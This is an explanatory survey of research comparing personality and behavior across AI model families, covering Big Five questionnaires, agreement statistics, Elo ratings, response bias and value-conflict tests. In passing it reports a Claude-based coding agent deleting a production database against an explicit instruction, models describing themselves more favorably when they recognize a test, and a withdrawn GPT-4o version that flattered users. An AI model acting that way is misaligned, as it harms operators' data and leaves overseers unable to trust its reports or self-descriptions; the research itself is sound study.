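# Comparative studies of personality and behavior across AI model families

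## Model families, versions and what counts as personality

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to text. A handful of companies build the ones most people use. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes GPT, Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, Meta makes Llama, and the Chinese company DeepSeek makes models of the same name. These models are about equally accurate on many everyday questions, but they differ in how long their answers are, how friendly they sound, how readily they help with questionable requests, how they bargain, and what they do when they work alone for hours. Researchers have tried to measure such differences since the early 2020s, at first mostly with personality questionnaires designed for people and later also with methods they developed themselves.

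*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with a prompt about the acronym HTTP. Every model shown deciphered it correctly. GPT-5.5 answered very briefly. The Claude and Mistral models wrote more engagingly, with more bold type and emojis, and Claude's answer was the longest. A test that marks only correctness would give all of them the same score. One reply to one prompt may be an accident, so a difference counts only if it recurs. The researchers based their measurements on 500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

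### Families and versions

A model family is all the models one developer releases under one name, such as Claude or Gemini. A version is one released model within a family, such as Claude Opus 4.7. A study can only test versions, but readers tend to remember its results as being about the family. A family-level difference is one that holds between most versions of one family and most versions of another. "Claude is warmer than GPT" claims such a difference, so testing it requires more than one version of each.

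Choosing which versions to compare is difficult because they can differ in product line as well as release date. Findeis and colleagues followed Claude through Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Opus is a larger and more expensive line than Sonnet, so a change between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 could come from the later date or from the switch of line.

Two OpenAI models with "GPT-5" in their names differ even more. Findeis and colleagues score each trait from −1 to 1 with the help of a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is the reference point, at 0. For the use of bold and italic type, they reported −0.65 for GPT-5 in the first version of their paper and 0.69 for GPT-5-Chat, a variant for chat, in the revised version. Someone who knows only that a study tested "GPT-5" therefore cannot tell whether the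 model used far more bold and italic type than GPT-4o or far less.

Models with almost the same name can behave differently. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, a similarly named experimental model was available on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Findeis and colleagues used a judge model to compare the two models' answers to the same prompts, and found the experimental one wordier in nearly every pair (a score of 0.97) and also more enthusiastic (0.95). Anyone who chose the public model because of how the experimental one behaved on Chatbot Arena would have got a quite different model.

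### The programming interface and the app

Researchers usually access a model through its programming interface (API), which lets their code send text to the developer's servers and receive a reply. Most of the public uses the model in a consumer app such as ChatGPT, where the company normally adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that comes before the user's first message. The app may also run a slightly different version of the model, and some apps let users pick a personality from a menu.

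The first version of *Feedback Forensics*, by Findeis and colleagues, compares GPT-4o's answers to a question about HTTP in ChatGPT and through the standard API. The ChatGPT version used more bold type and emojis. This single example shows that the name "GPT-4o" covered versions that behaved differently, but it does not separate the effect of the system prompt from that of a different underlying model version.

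In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) specifies that this was a version in the ChatGPT interface, so a researcher testing only the standard API version at the time could have missed the episode. Findeis and colleagues accessed every model in their own comparisons through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' APIs. They measured default personalities, which they think many users still get even where a service offers other settings. That is plausible, but the default in the API may differ from the default in the app.

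### Two definitions of personality

In psychology, personality means a person's "characteristic patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior". Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, carry this definition over to models, though they call the result "synthetic" personality to keep the two apart. Psychologists most often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five:

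- Openness to experience: curiosity, imagination and willingness to consider new ideas.
- Conscientiousness: self-control, diligence and attention to detail.
- Extraversion: energy, boldness and enjoyment of company.
- Agreeableness: kindness, sympathy and willingness to cooperate.
- Neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety, sadness and irritation.

A person who takes a Big Five test rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" on a five-point scale, and the ratings for each trait combine into a score. Researchers can give a model the same statements and scale.

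The other definition comes from people who compare chatbots. Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes a model's responses from those of other models and that people do not commonly consider a capability. This includes writing style but excludes coding skill. Findeis calls this a colloquial sense of the word rather than a psychometric one. The 40 traits he and his colleagues use include emojis, humor, rhetorical questions, refusals and agreement with a user who is wrong.

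The psychological definition leaves out much of what users notice. Big Five tests don't cover answer length, formatting, refusals or a habit of ending on a follow-up question. They also wouldn't have caught the OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins, which the company traced to flawed personality training. Using the definition also means accepting two assumptions behind human tests, that people behave consistently across certain situations and that their descriptions of themselves roughly match what they do. Findeis doubts that either holds for language models, and cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which many models contradicted themselves on Big Five questions in ways that human respondents typically would not.

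Serapio-García and colleagues tested whether that worry was justified in 18 models of the time, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM. They found the scores reliable and valid for some models under particular prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, keeps both qualifications. So human tests can work on a model, but researchers have to show that they work for the one being studied.

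The working definition has gaps too. It covers only what sets models apart, so it leaves out anything they all share. Findeis and colleagues measured how often responses raise ethical considerations, and ten versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini all scored between −0.06 and 0.11. By this definition, raising ethical points is barely a trait of any of them, even if a newcomer to chatbots would find it the most striking thing about all ten. The definition also doesn't claim that features belong together. It lists friendliness and emojis separately, whereas a psychologist would ask whether one disposition explains both.

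The line between personality and capability is also blurred. The 40 traits include "is more factually correct" and "more strictly follows the requested output format", which many engineers would consider capabilities.

The working definition is still the more useful of the two for comparing model families, provided we add psychology's requirement that a trait be regular. A trait is then a regular feature of how a model responds that sets it apart from other models and is not a capability. The Big Five are one possible set of traits.

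### Cohen's kappa

Much of the evidence depends on raters, human or machine, who judge which of two responses shows more of a trait. If two raters often agree, that looks reassuring, but they would agree fairly often by guessing. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance alone. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

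Suppose two raters read 100 pairs of responses, A and B, and pick the warmer one in each. They both pick A in 45 pairs and both pick B in 35, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. One rater picks A 60 times in total and the other 50 times. By chance, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the pairs and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

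Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. In *Feedback Forensics*, two annotators from the research team labeled 101 pairs of responses by hand, first deciding whether a given trait applied to each pair. For politeness they agreed in 78% of cases, yet kappa was only 0.09. These figures imply a p_e of about 0.76, meaning that both annotators favored the same label so strongly that chance alone would have produced nearly all of their agreement. For refusals, agreement was 98% and kappa was 0.74. Findeis and colleagues caution that the same percentage of agreement yields a lower kappa when a trait is very rare or very common.

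Findeis and colleagues use a variant of kappa that affects how to read their trait scores. When a judge model sees the two responses in random order, they set chance agreement (p_e) at 0.5, so kappa equals twice the observed agreement minus one.

### Elo scores

Other studies ask raters to choose a winner between two models, many times over, and turn the choices into a ranking. The usual tool is the Elo score, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

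P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A's win rate is about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

Only the differences between Elo ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model changes no prediction. A rating of 1,300 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1,300 on another. The formula also places all models on a single scale, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. Elo ratings can't accurately represent models that beat each other in a circle, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. What the scale measures depends on the question raters are asked. Asking them to pick the warmer response produces a scale of warmth, while asking for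 the better response produces a scale of general preference that mixes warmth, length and correctness.

### Three kinds of replication

Replication means finding a result again. With language models there are three ways to do it, and they guard against different mistakes.

Repeating a study with the same models, prompts and scoring catches chance results and plain errors, but it also reproduces any bias in the scoring. An exact repeat becomes impossible once companies withdraw the models, a limitation that Findeis and colleagues note even though they have published their code and data. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick is already unavailable. The Chatbot Arena team released a set of the model's responses, so anyone can score those again, but nobody can ask it new questions.

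Testing newer versions shows whether a trait belongs to the family or only to one release. For bold and italic type, GPT-5-Chat scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.71, so a study of that pair would have found no difference between the families. In the next pair, GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.50 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.65, and in the pair after that, GPT-5.3-Chat scored −0.43 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68. Gemini uses more bold and italic type than GPT across most of these versions, as a family-level difference requires, but it took three versions of each to see this.

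The most demanding replication measures the same trait by another method. Serapio-García and colleagues took a first step by giving each model two questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, and checking whether high extraversion scores on one went with high scores on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Both questionnaires, however, rely on the model's description of itself. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on any questionnaire and then behave aggressively in real tasks. A stronger check compares questionnaire scores with behavior. If they disagree, the trait may be an artifact of one method, or the two methods may be measuring different things under one name, and finding out which can take further work.

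### Kinds of evidence

Questionnaires collect self-reports, which are a model's answers about itself. Forced choices make a model rank one value above another, and compliance tests record whether it helps fully, helps partly or refuses. Judge models can compare thousands of ordinary responses for formality, wordiness and confidence, provided that their judgments agree well enough with people's and with one another's. In blind comparisons, people choose between responses without knowing which model wrote which. Tests of warmth, empathy and flattery present a model with someone who is upset, mistaken or hoping for praise, often played by a second language model. Repeated games and negotiations show whether a model cooperates, retaliates or bluffs when its result depends on another player. Long-running agents are models that use software tools to pursue a task with little supervision, and they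 leave a record of what each model did over hours or days.

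## Personality questionnaires answered by the models

A personality inventory is a questionnaire such as a Big Five test. Researchers give the same inventory to several chatbots and compare their scores with one another or with people's scores.

### How a model takes the test

To measure the Big Five traits, researchers often use the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements, or the IPIP-NEO, which has 300. A program sends the model each statement with an instruction and a rating scale, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

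Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, followed this procedure with nine models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They gave each model seven inventories, with 157 statements in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English, which made 14,130 questions across the nine models. If a model refused or gave a reply that matched none of the options, the program asked again. The researchers counted a statement as unanswered only after five failed attempts.

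Agreeing with a questionnaire statement can raise or lower a trait score, depending on the statement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as examples for neuroticism. Agreeing with the first raises the neuroticism score, and agreeing with the second lowers it. Psychologists call the first statement forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they score an answer x to a reverse-keyed statement as 6 − x. A model that answers 2 to the first statement and 4 to the second therefore gets 2 and 6 − 4 = 2, for a low average of 2.

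Suppose another model answers 4 to both. Its scores are 4 and 2, which average to 3. That average may reflect only a habit of agreeing, rather than a middling level of neuroticism, because the model agreed both that it worries and that it keeps its cool.

Repeating a questionnaire shows how much of the difference between models is noise. Shao and colleagues found that runs of the same model resembled each other much more closely than they resembled runs of other models. Classifiers trained on some of the runs identified the model behind a new run from its ratings 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found less reason to think such scores are steady. Still, under one fixed procedure, the answers clearly differ by model, though it is harder to say whether these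 are differences in personality.

### Reliability and validity in 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues checked models' questionnaire answers with the methods psychologists use to check human tests. These methods need many respondents, and a model is only one, so they made each model play 1,250 respondents by combining 50 short biographies with five wordings of the instruction and five wordings of the answer scale. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that fit the biography. One biography describes someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Each simulated respondent rated 419 statements, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The statements came from two Big Five inventories and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity.

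They then asked four things of the answers:

- Reliability: do statements about the same trait get consistent answers? The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form it is α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. A value near 1 means that the statements move together.
- Convergent validity: do the two inventories agree about the same trait?
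- Discriminant validity: is that agreement clearly stronger than the correlation between different traits? The researchers wanted an average gap of at least 0.40.
- Criterion validity: do the scores relate to other tests as they do in people, so that agreeable respondents report less aggression?

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. The base version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, while the instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The convergent correlations of the three Llama 2 base models were close to zero, compared with 0.59 for the smallest chat version and about 0.8 for the two larger ones. GPT-4o and the largest instruction-tuned PaLM reached 0.90.

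Discriminant validity was the hardest check to pass. Only five of the 18 models had an average gap of 0.40 or more. The gap was 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the models that fell short, scores for supposedly different traits were too strongly correlated to count as separate measurements.

These results are impressive for the best models. But the variation came largely from the biographies, so a high score shows that a model can play many characters consistently. The scores don't show how a model answers with no character to play, or whether one model's default differs from another's, which a comparison of families needs to establish. The 18 models also included no version of Claude, Gemini or Grok.

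### The profile most models share

Most models describe themselves in much the same way when they aren't assigned a character. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. The researchers questioned seven models in German, ten times each, and compared the answers with those of 70 people. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the most recent was Gemini 2.5. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people described themselves.

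The models and the people also answered open questions about their interests, hopes and behavior under stress. Ten human raters read the answers and scored the models higher than the people on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. The models therefore came across favorably in free text as well as in ratings, although both are self-descriptions.

Shao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most rated themselves fairly high on openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low on wanting some groups to dominate others, excusing their own wrongdoing and sadistic impulses. On every Big Five trait except extraversion, the models' scores were generally higher than those of a human sample and varied less.

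Part of this profile appears to come from instruction tuning. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the tuned ones more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Conscientiousness and extraversion did not change significantly. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful, polite and calm, so it is unsurprising that the chatbots describe themselves that way. This makes model families harder to compare, because it leaves little room for them to differ on the traits that the inventories measure.

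### Contrasts between families

The nine models in Shao and colleagues' study differed, though not always by family. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly identical profiles, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were broadly alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were far apart, including on conscientiousness and emotional stability, so the data show no single Gemini profile. There may be a Claude profile, but the two Claude models belong to the same generation and a later one could differ. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the clearest outlier and the most accepting of dominance and inequality between groups.

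The share of statements left unanswered also varied, both between families and within them. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% unanswered, Kimi-K2 20%, and the Claude models about 3%. Within families, Gemini 2.5 Flash left 17% unanswered and Flash-Lite 2%, while GPT-5.4 left 11% and its mini version 5%. These gaps make it unsafe to attribute a single rate to a whole family.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves between 464 pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then placed each model on six axes derived from public ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. One axis runs from Angel to Demon. Four GPT versions, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, leaned towards Angel by 3.05 to 4.37 points, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 by 4.31 and 4.39. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards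 Angel by 2.01 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.46.

Both Claude versions described themselves in less angelic terms than all of these GPT and Gemini versions, by about one point or more. This pattern is consistent with a family-level difference, but the evidence is weak. The two Claude versions differ from each other by 1.55 points, more than the smallest gap between the families. The researchers also collected only one rating per pair from each model, so it is unclear how much the scores would change in a second run, and their paper gives two different settings for the randomness of the answers.

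In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They asked the models open questions about their past and their worries, then gave them about twenty psychological tests in the same role. All three reported high openness and agreeableness and low neuroticism. Grok was consistently more extraverted and conscientious, ChatGPT was more introverted and less conscientious, and Gemini was introverted but highly conscientious. The Grok result comes from two product modes of Grok 4, so it describes one generation in one unusual role.

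The contrasts were much larger on tests of distress. The GAD-7 asks seven questions about anxiety and gives a total from 0 to 21. In people, 5 marks the start of mild anxiety, 10 of moderate and 15 of severe. Khadangi and colleagues gave it either one question at a time or all at once:

| Model and mode | One question at a time | All questions at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
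| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

When shown all the questions at once, ChatGPT and Grok often identified the test and answered near the healthy end of the scale. Gemini often kept reporting severe symptoms even after identifying the test, so in this format it scored at least 9 points above every ChatGPT and Grok mode in the table. When the questions were asked one at a time, Gemini 3.0 Fast scored the same as both Grok modes, and scores within ChatGPT ranged from 0 in Instant mode to 12 in Extended Thinking.

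The imagined therapist's style mattered even more. In a further experiment with 100 sessions, the researchers varied this style and gave the GAD-7 one question at a time. Scores were moderate or severe in 80% of sessions with a warm style, 96% with a cognitive-therapy style, and none with a neutral style or one that stressed boundaries. Such scores reflect both the model and the role, so they should not be read as the model's usual level of anxiety. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting steadier scores for personality than for symptoms.

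In the study by Khadangi and colleagues, Claude repeatedly declined to be a client, saying that it had no feelings to report and turning the concern back to the user. The Claude models tested by Shao and colleagues, who gave every model rules for applying human statements to an AI, left only about 3% of statements unanswered. Claude's refusal therefore seems to stem from the role of a suffering patient, and perhaps from the product in which Khadangi and colleagues used it, more than from questionnaires in general.

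### Type labels

Some researchers report a four-letter type such as INTJ instead of scores. Each letter, such as I for introverted or E for extraverted, records only which side of a midpoint the model's score falls on. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore get different letters, while two with very different scores can share one. Khadangi and colleagues most often got INTP for ChatGPT and ENTJ for Grok, but Gemini switched between INFJ and INTJ depending on how they prompted it. The labels don't show how large that change was. Readers may also infer a whole character, such as an executive or a wounded counsellor, from what are only four coarse measurements.

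### Habits of agreeing and of looking good

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) ask whether Big Five inventories are appropriate for describing models at all, and whether they detect real differences between models. Meyer and colleagues report the most negative result so far on the second question. They gave a 300-statement inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open-weight and ten proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same inventory.

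Their method uses the two directions of statement. Let F be a respondent's average answer to forward-keyed statements and R the average answer to reverse-keyed ones, before any flipping. On a five-point scale the midpoint is 3, and

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The model that answered 2 and 4 in the earlier example has a trait score of 2 and a bias of 0. The one that answered 4 to both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Its answers lean towards the upper end of the scale but show no sign of either high or low neuroticism.

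People who agree more that they worry tend to agree less that they keep their cool. For neuroticism, the correlation between agreement with such opposite kinds of statement was −0.82 among people but +0.68 among models, so models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is this correlation. That gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the open models gave the same number to every statement.

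The bias also inflates measured reliability. If all statements on a scale are scored in the same direction, a model that favors high numbers will look consistent. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the more evenly an instrument mixed statements scored in opposite directions, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95. Alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on one-directional instruments and around zero or below on balanced ones.

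Meyer and colleagues conclude that earlier profiles need re-evaluation, including those by Serapio-García and colleagues. The objection has less force against that work because its 300-statement inventory is nearly balanced. A general habit of agreeing would therefore have lowered alpha, as it may have done in the base model with an alpha of −0.55. Alphas above 0.90 on a balanced inventory mean that the simulated characters differed in the content of their answers. The objection does undermine comparisons between models' default scores, which are the comparisons that matter for model families.

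The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, showed less response bias than the open models. Their bias across the personality and risk instruments averaged 0.23, against 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. It matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on extraversion. Checking against reverse-keyed statements is therefore more important for a claim that Grok is more extraverted than for a claim that it is more conscientious.

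Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is harder to detect. Someone who wants to seem calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would. The bias therefore affects the trait score, and comparing F with R cannot reveal it. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports the effect in GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2, models from 2024 and earlier. The models described themselves more favorably when they seemed able to tell that they were being tested, and the effect was stronger in larger and more recent models.

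ChatGPT's GAD-7 scores fell to 0 once it could see the whole test, which looks like the same effect in a newer model. This effect could partly explain any of the traits the models share. If families differ in how readily they recognize a test, or in how they respond when they do, that alone could produce a contrast between them in agreeableness or neuroticism.

### Whether self-report predicts behavior

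Han and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from small versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

In the risk task, the researchers told the model that some of 32 cards carried a penalty and asked it how many to turn over. To test for flattery, they gave the model a moral dilemma, repeated it with a user's contrary opinion, and recorded whether the model switched its answer. Other tasks measured social stereotypes, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same on review. The researchers ran each questionnaire and task three times with every combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness,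 giving 27 results per model.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people suggests, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The share was higher for large models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's was clearly above chance. These figures give no reason to assume that newer models would do better, though they might.

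The study's design limits what it can show about differences between model families. To calculate the percentages for each model, Han and colleagues checked whether the model behaved more agreeably under the conditions in which it also described itself as more agreeable. Someone choosing between Claude and GPT wants to know whether the model with the higher agreeableness score behaves more agreeably than the other. A questionnaire could predict such differences between models even if it didn't predict changes within a single model, but 12 models is a small sample for testing this.

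The same researchers also told the models to be agreeable. This changed how the models described themselves far more reliably than it changed whether they gave in to a user. A statistical model could easily use the questionnaire scores to identify which runs had the instruction, with coefficients for agreeableness between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the wording. It mostly could not do so using the flattery task, where the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.32.

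Other experiments of this kind have found effects on behavior. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting Big Five traits changes results on tests of capability and safety. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models to express a trait, the trait also showed in the social media posts the models wrote.

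Whether an assigned trait affects a model's behavior seems to depend on the task. The studies that find an effect don't show that a model's default questionnaire scores predict its behavior. Telling a model to be agreeable can raise both its agreeableness score and its cooperation, even if the scores of uninstructed models don't predict how much they cooperate.

Prama and colleagues use real incidents to argue that models don't always behave as they describe themselves. Nearly all their models rated themselves as knowledgeable, yet lawyers have submitted court filings with cases that ChatGPT invented. Models also rated themselves as fairly careful and well behaved, yet in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. The incidents are good evidence that a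 flattering self-description doesn't guarantee good behavior. They can't show whether a model that rates itself as more careful than its rivals really is. Testing that would require measuring the behavior of the same versions that filled in the questionnaire, and Prama and colleagues measured no behavior.

Defenders of questionnaires mostly accept that this work remains to be done. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to validate an evaluation and to "test how well it can predict behaviour in the real world". That is a fair defense of the framework, but the test is still needed. Meyer and colleagues suspect that statements such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong instrument, but they don't conclude that models lack stable dispositions. They call for tests built for language models,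 in which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions.

Shao and colleagues defend a more modest use of the answers, as a signature of a deployed model, and say that further work must establish when this signature predicts behavior. A developer could give a model the same questionnaire every month and check whether the signature had changed. The agreeableness score doesn't have to measure agreeableness for this purpose, as long as it remains stable while the model is unchanged.

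## Forced choices between values, and compliance with requests

Competing models can all say on a questionnaire that they value both honesty and kindness. Models that endorse the same values can still differ on a forced choice, which is a request where more of one good thing means less of another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a paragraph for a board meeting promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. A model that writes the paragraph as asked puts the instruction ahead of the company's interests, and one that adds caveats does the reverse.

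Forced choices also reduce two biases that affect questionnaires. A model that tends to agree can't agree with both sides of a conflict, and a tendency to give answers that look good has little effect when both options look good. But researchers learn only which value a model ranks above another. A model that ranks honesty above kindness may still be kinder than one with the opposite ranking.

### Value conflicts put to 12 models

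In a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that earlier research had extracted from real conversations with Claude. For each pair, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3 wrote a user request that required a trade-off between the two values.

Neutral requests often get neutral answers, so the researchers had the models write two more variants of each request, in which the user strongly favors one value or the other. After removing refusals and unfinished texts, they had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

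Twelve models answered them: five versions of Claude from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers in two steps, because asking a judge model directly for a numerical score often gives inconsistent results. Claude Opus 4 first wrote a scale for each value, with seven possible ways to answer the request, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favor of it). A judge model then matched each of the 12 models' answers to a point on each scale.

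The disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value:

D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

In one of the scenarios, an internet company serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge poorer customers less. The values in conflict are social equity and business effectiveness. The scores below are invented, for four imaginary models:

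| Value (invented scores) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social equity | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.06 |
| Business effectiveness | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.71 |

For social equity, the scores differ from their mean by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences average 4.25, so the standard deviation is 2.06. D is the larger of the two standard deviations, 2.06 and 0.71, so it is 2.06. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so a D of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. Averaging the two standard deviations would have given 1.38, which is below the threshold, and the researchers would have missed this scenario.

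The invented scores also show that the test does not strictly force a choice. Model B scores 5 on equity and 4 on business effectiveness, so its answer favors both. The request puts the two values in conflict, but each is scored on its own scale, so a model can find a compromise and score well on both.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 distinct requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The requests were meant to make models disagree, so these counts don't measure how often models disagree in everyday use.

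### Which values separated the families

The contrasts between families come from a different measurement, not from the 0–6 scores. Zhang and colleagues took 43,960 requests with high disagreement and asked Claude Opus 4 to name, in its own words, the values that each model expressed more distinctively than the others. They sorted these values into 26 categories and counted how often each model expressed values in each category.

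Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and towards professional and technical excellence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 leaned towards emotional depth and critical thinking. Grok's place is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues group it with OpenAI's models under efficiency in their introduction but with Gemini under emotional depth in their results. Both could be true, since a model can score high in several categories.

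The model families didn't differ clearly in how often they expressed business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, or social equity and justice. Individual models still differed a great deal, and for some such values one model expressed the value 4.5 times as often as another. The internet-pricing scenario involves two of these values, business effectiveness and social equity. Zhang and colleagues report in a blog post that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for cheaper access in that scenario, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. But this compares two models on one request, and the wider count gives no reason to think that Claude models generally favor equity and GPT models profit.

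The study tested only one model each from Google and xAI, so it can't establish a family-level difference for Gemini or Grok. The evidence is better for Claude and OpenAI, with five models each. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether two models tended to express the same values on the same requests. The overlap was moderate between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but there was hardly any between Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

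A more serious problem is that Claude was involved in almost every step. The values came from Claude's conversations, Claude models wrote about two thirds of the requests, and Claude Opus 4, one of the 12 models tested, named the values and wrote the scales. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list favors values Claude expresses strongly and that Claude judges may add their own bias. Their prompt for matching answers to the scales also labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, so a judge that associates Claude with ethics could find more ethics in answers labeled as Claude's. The contrast in ethical responsibility therefore needs to be confirmed with a judge from another family that doesn't see the names.

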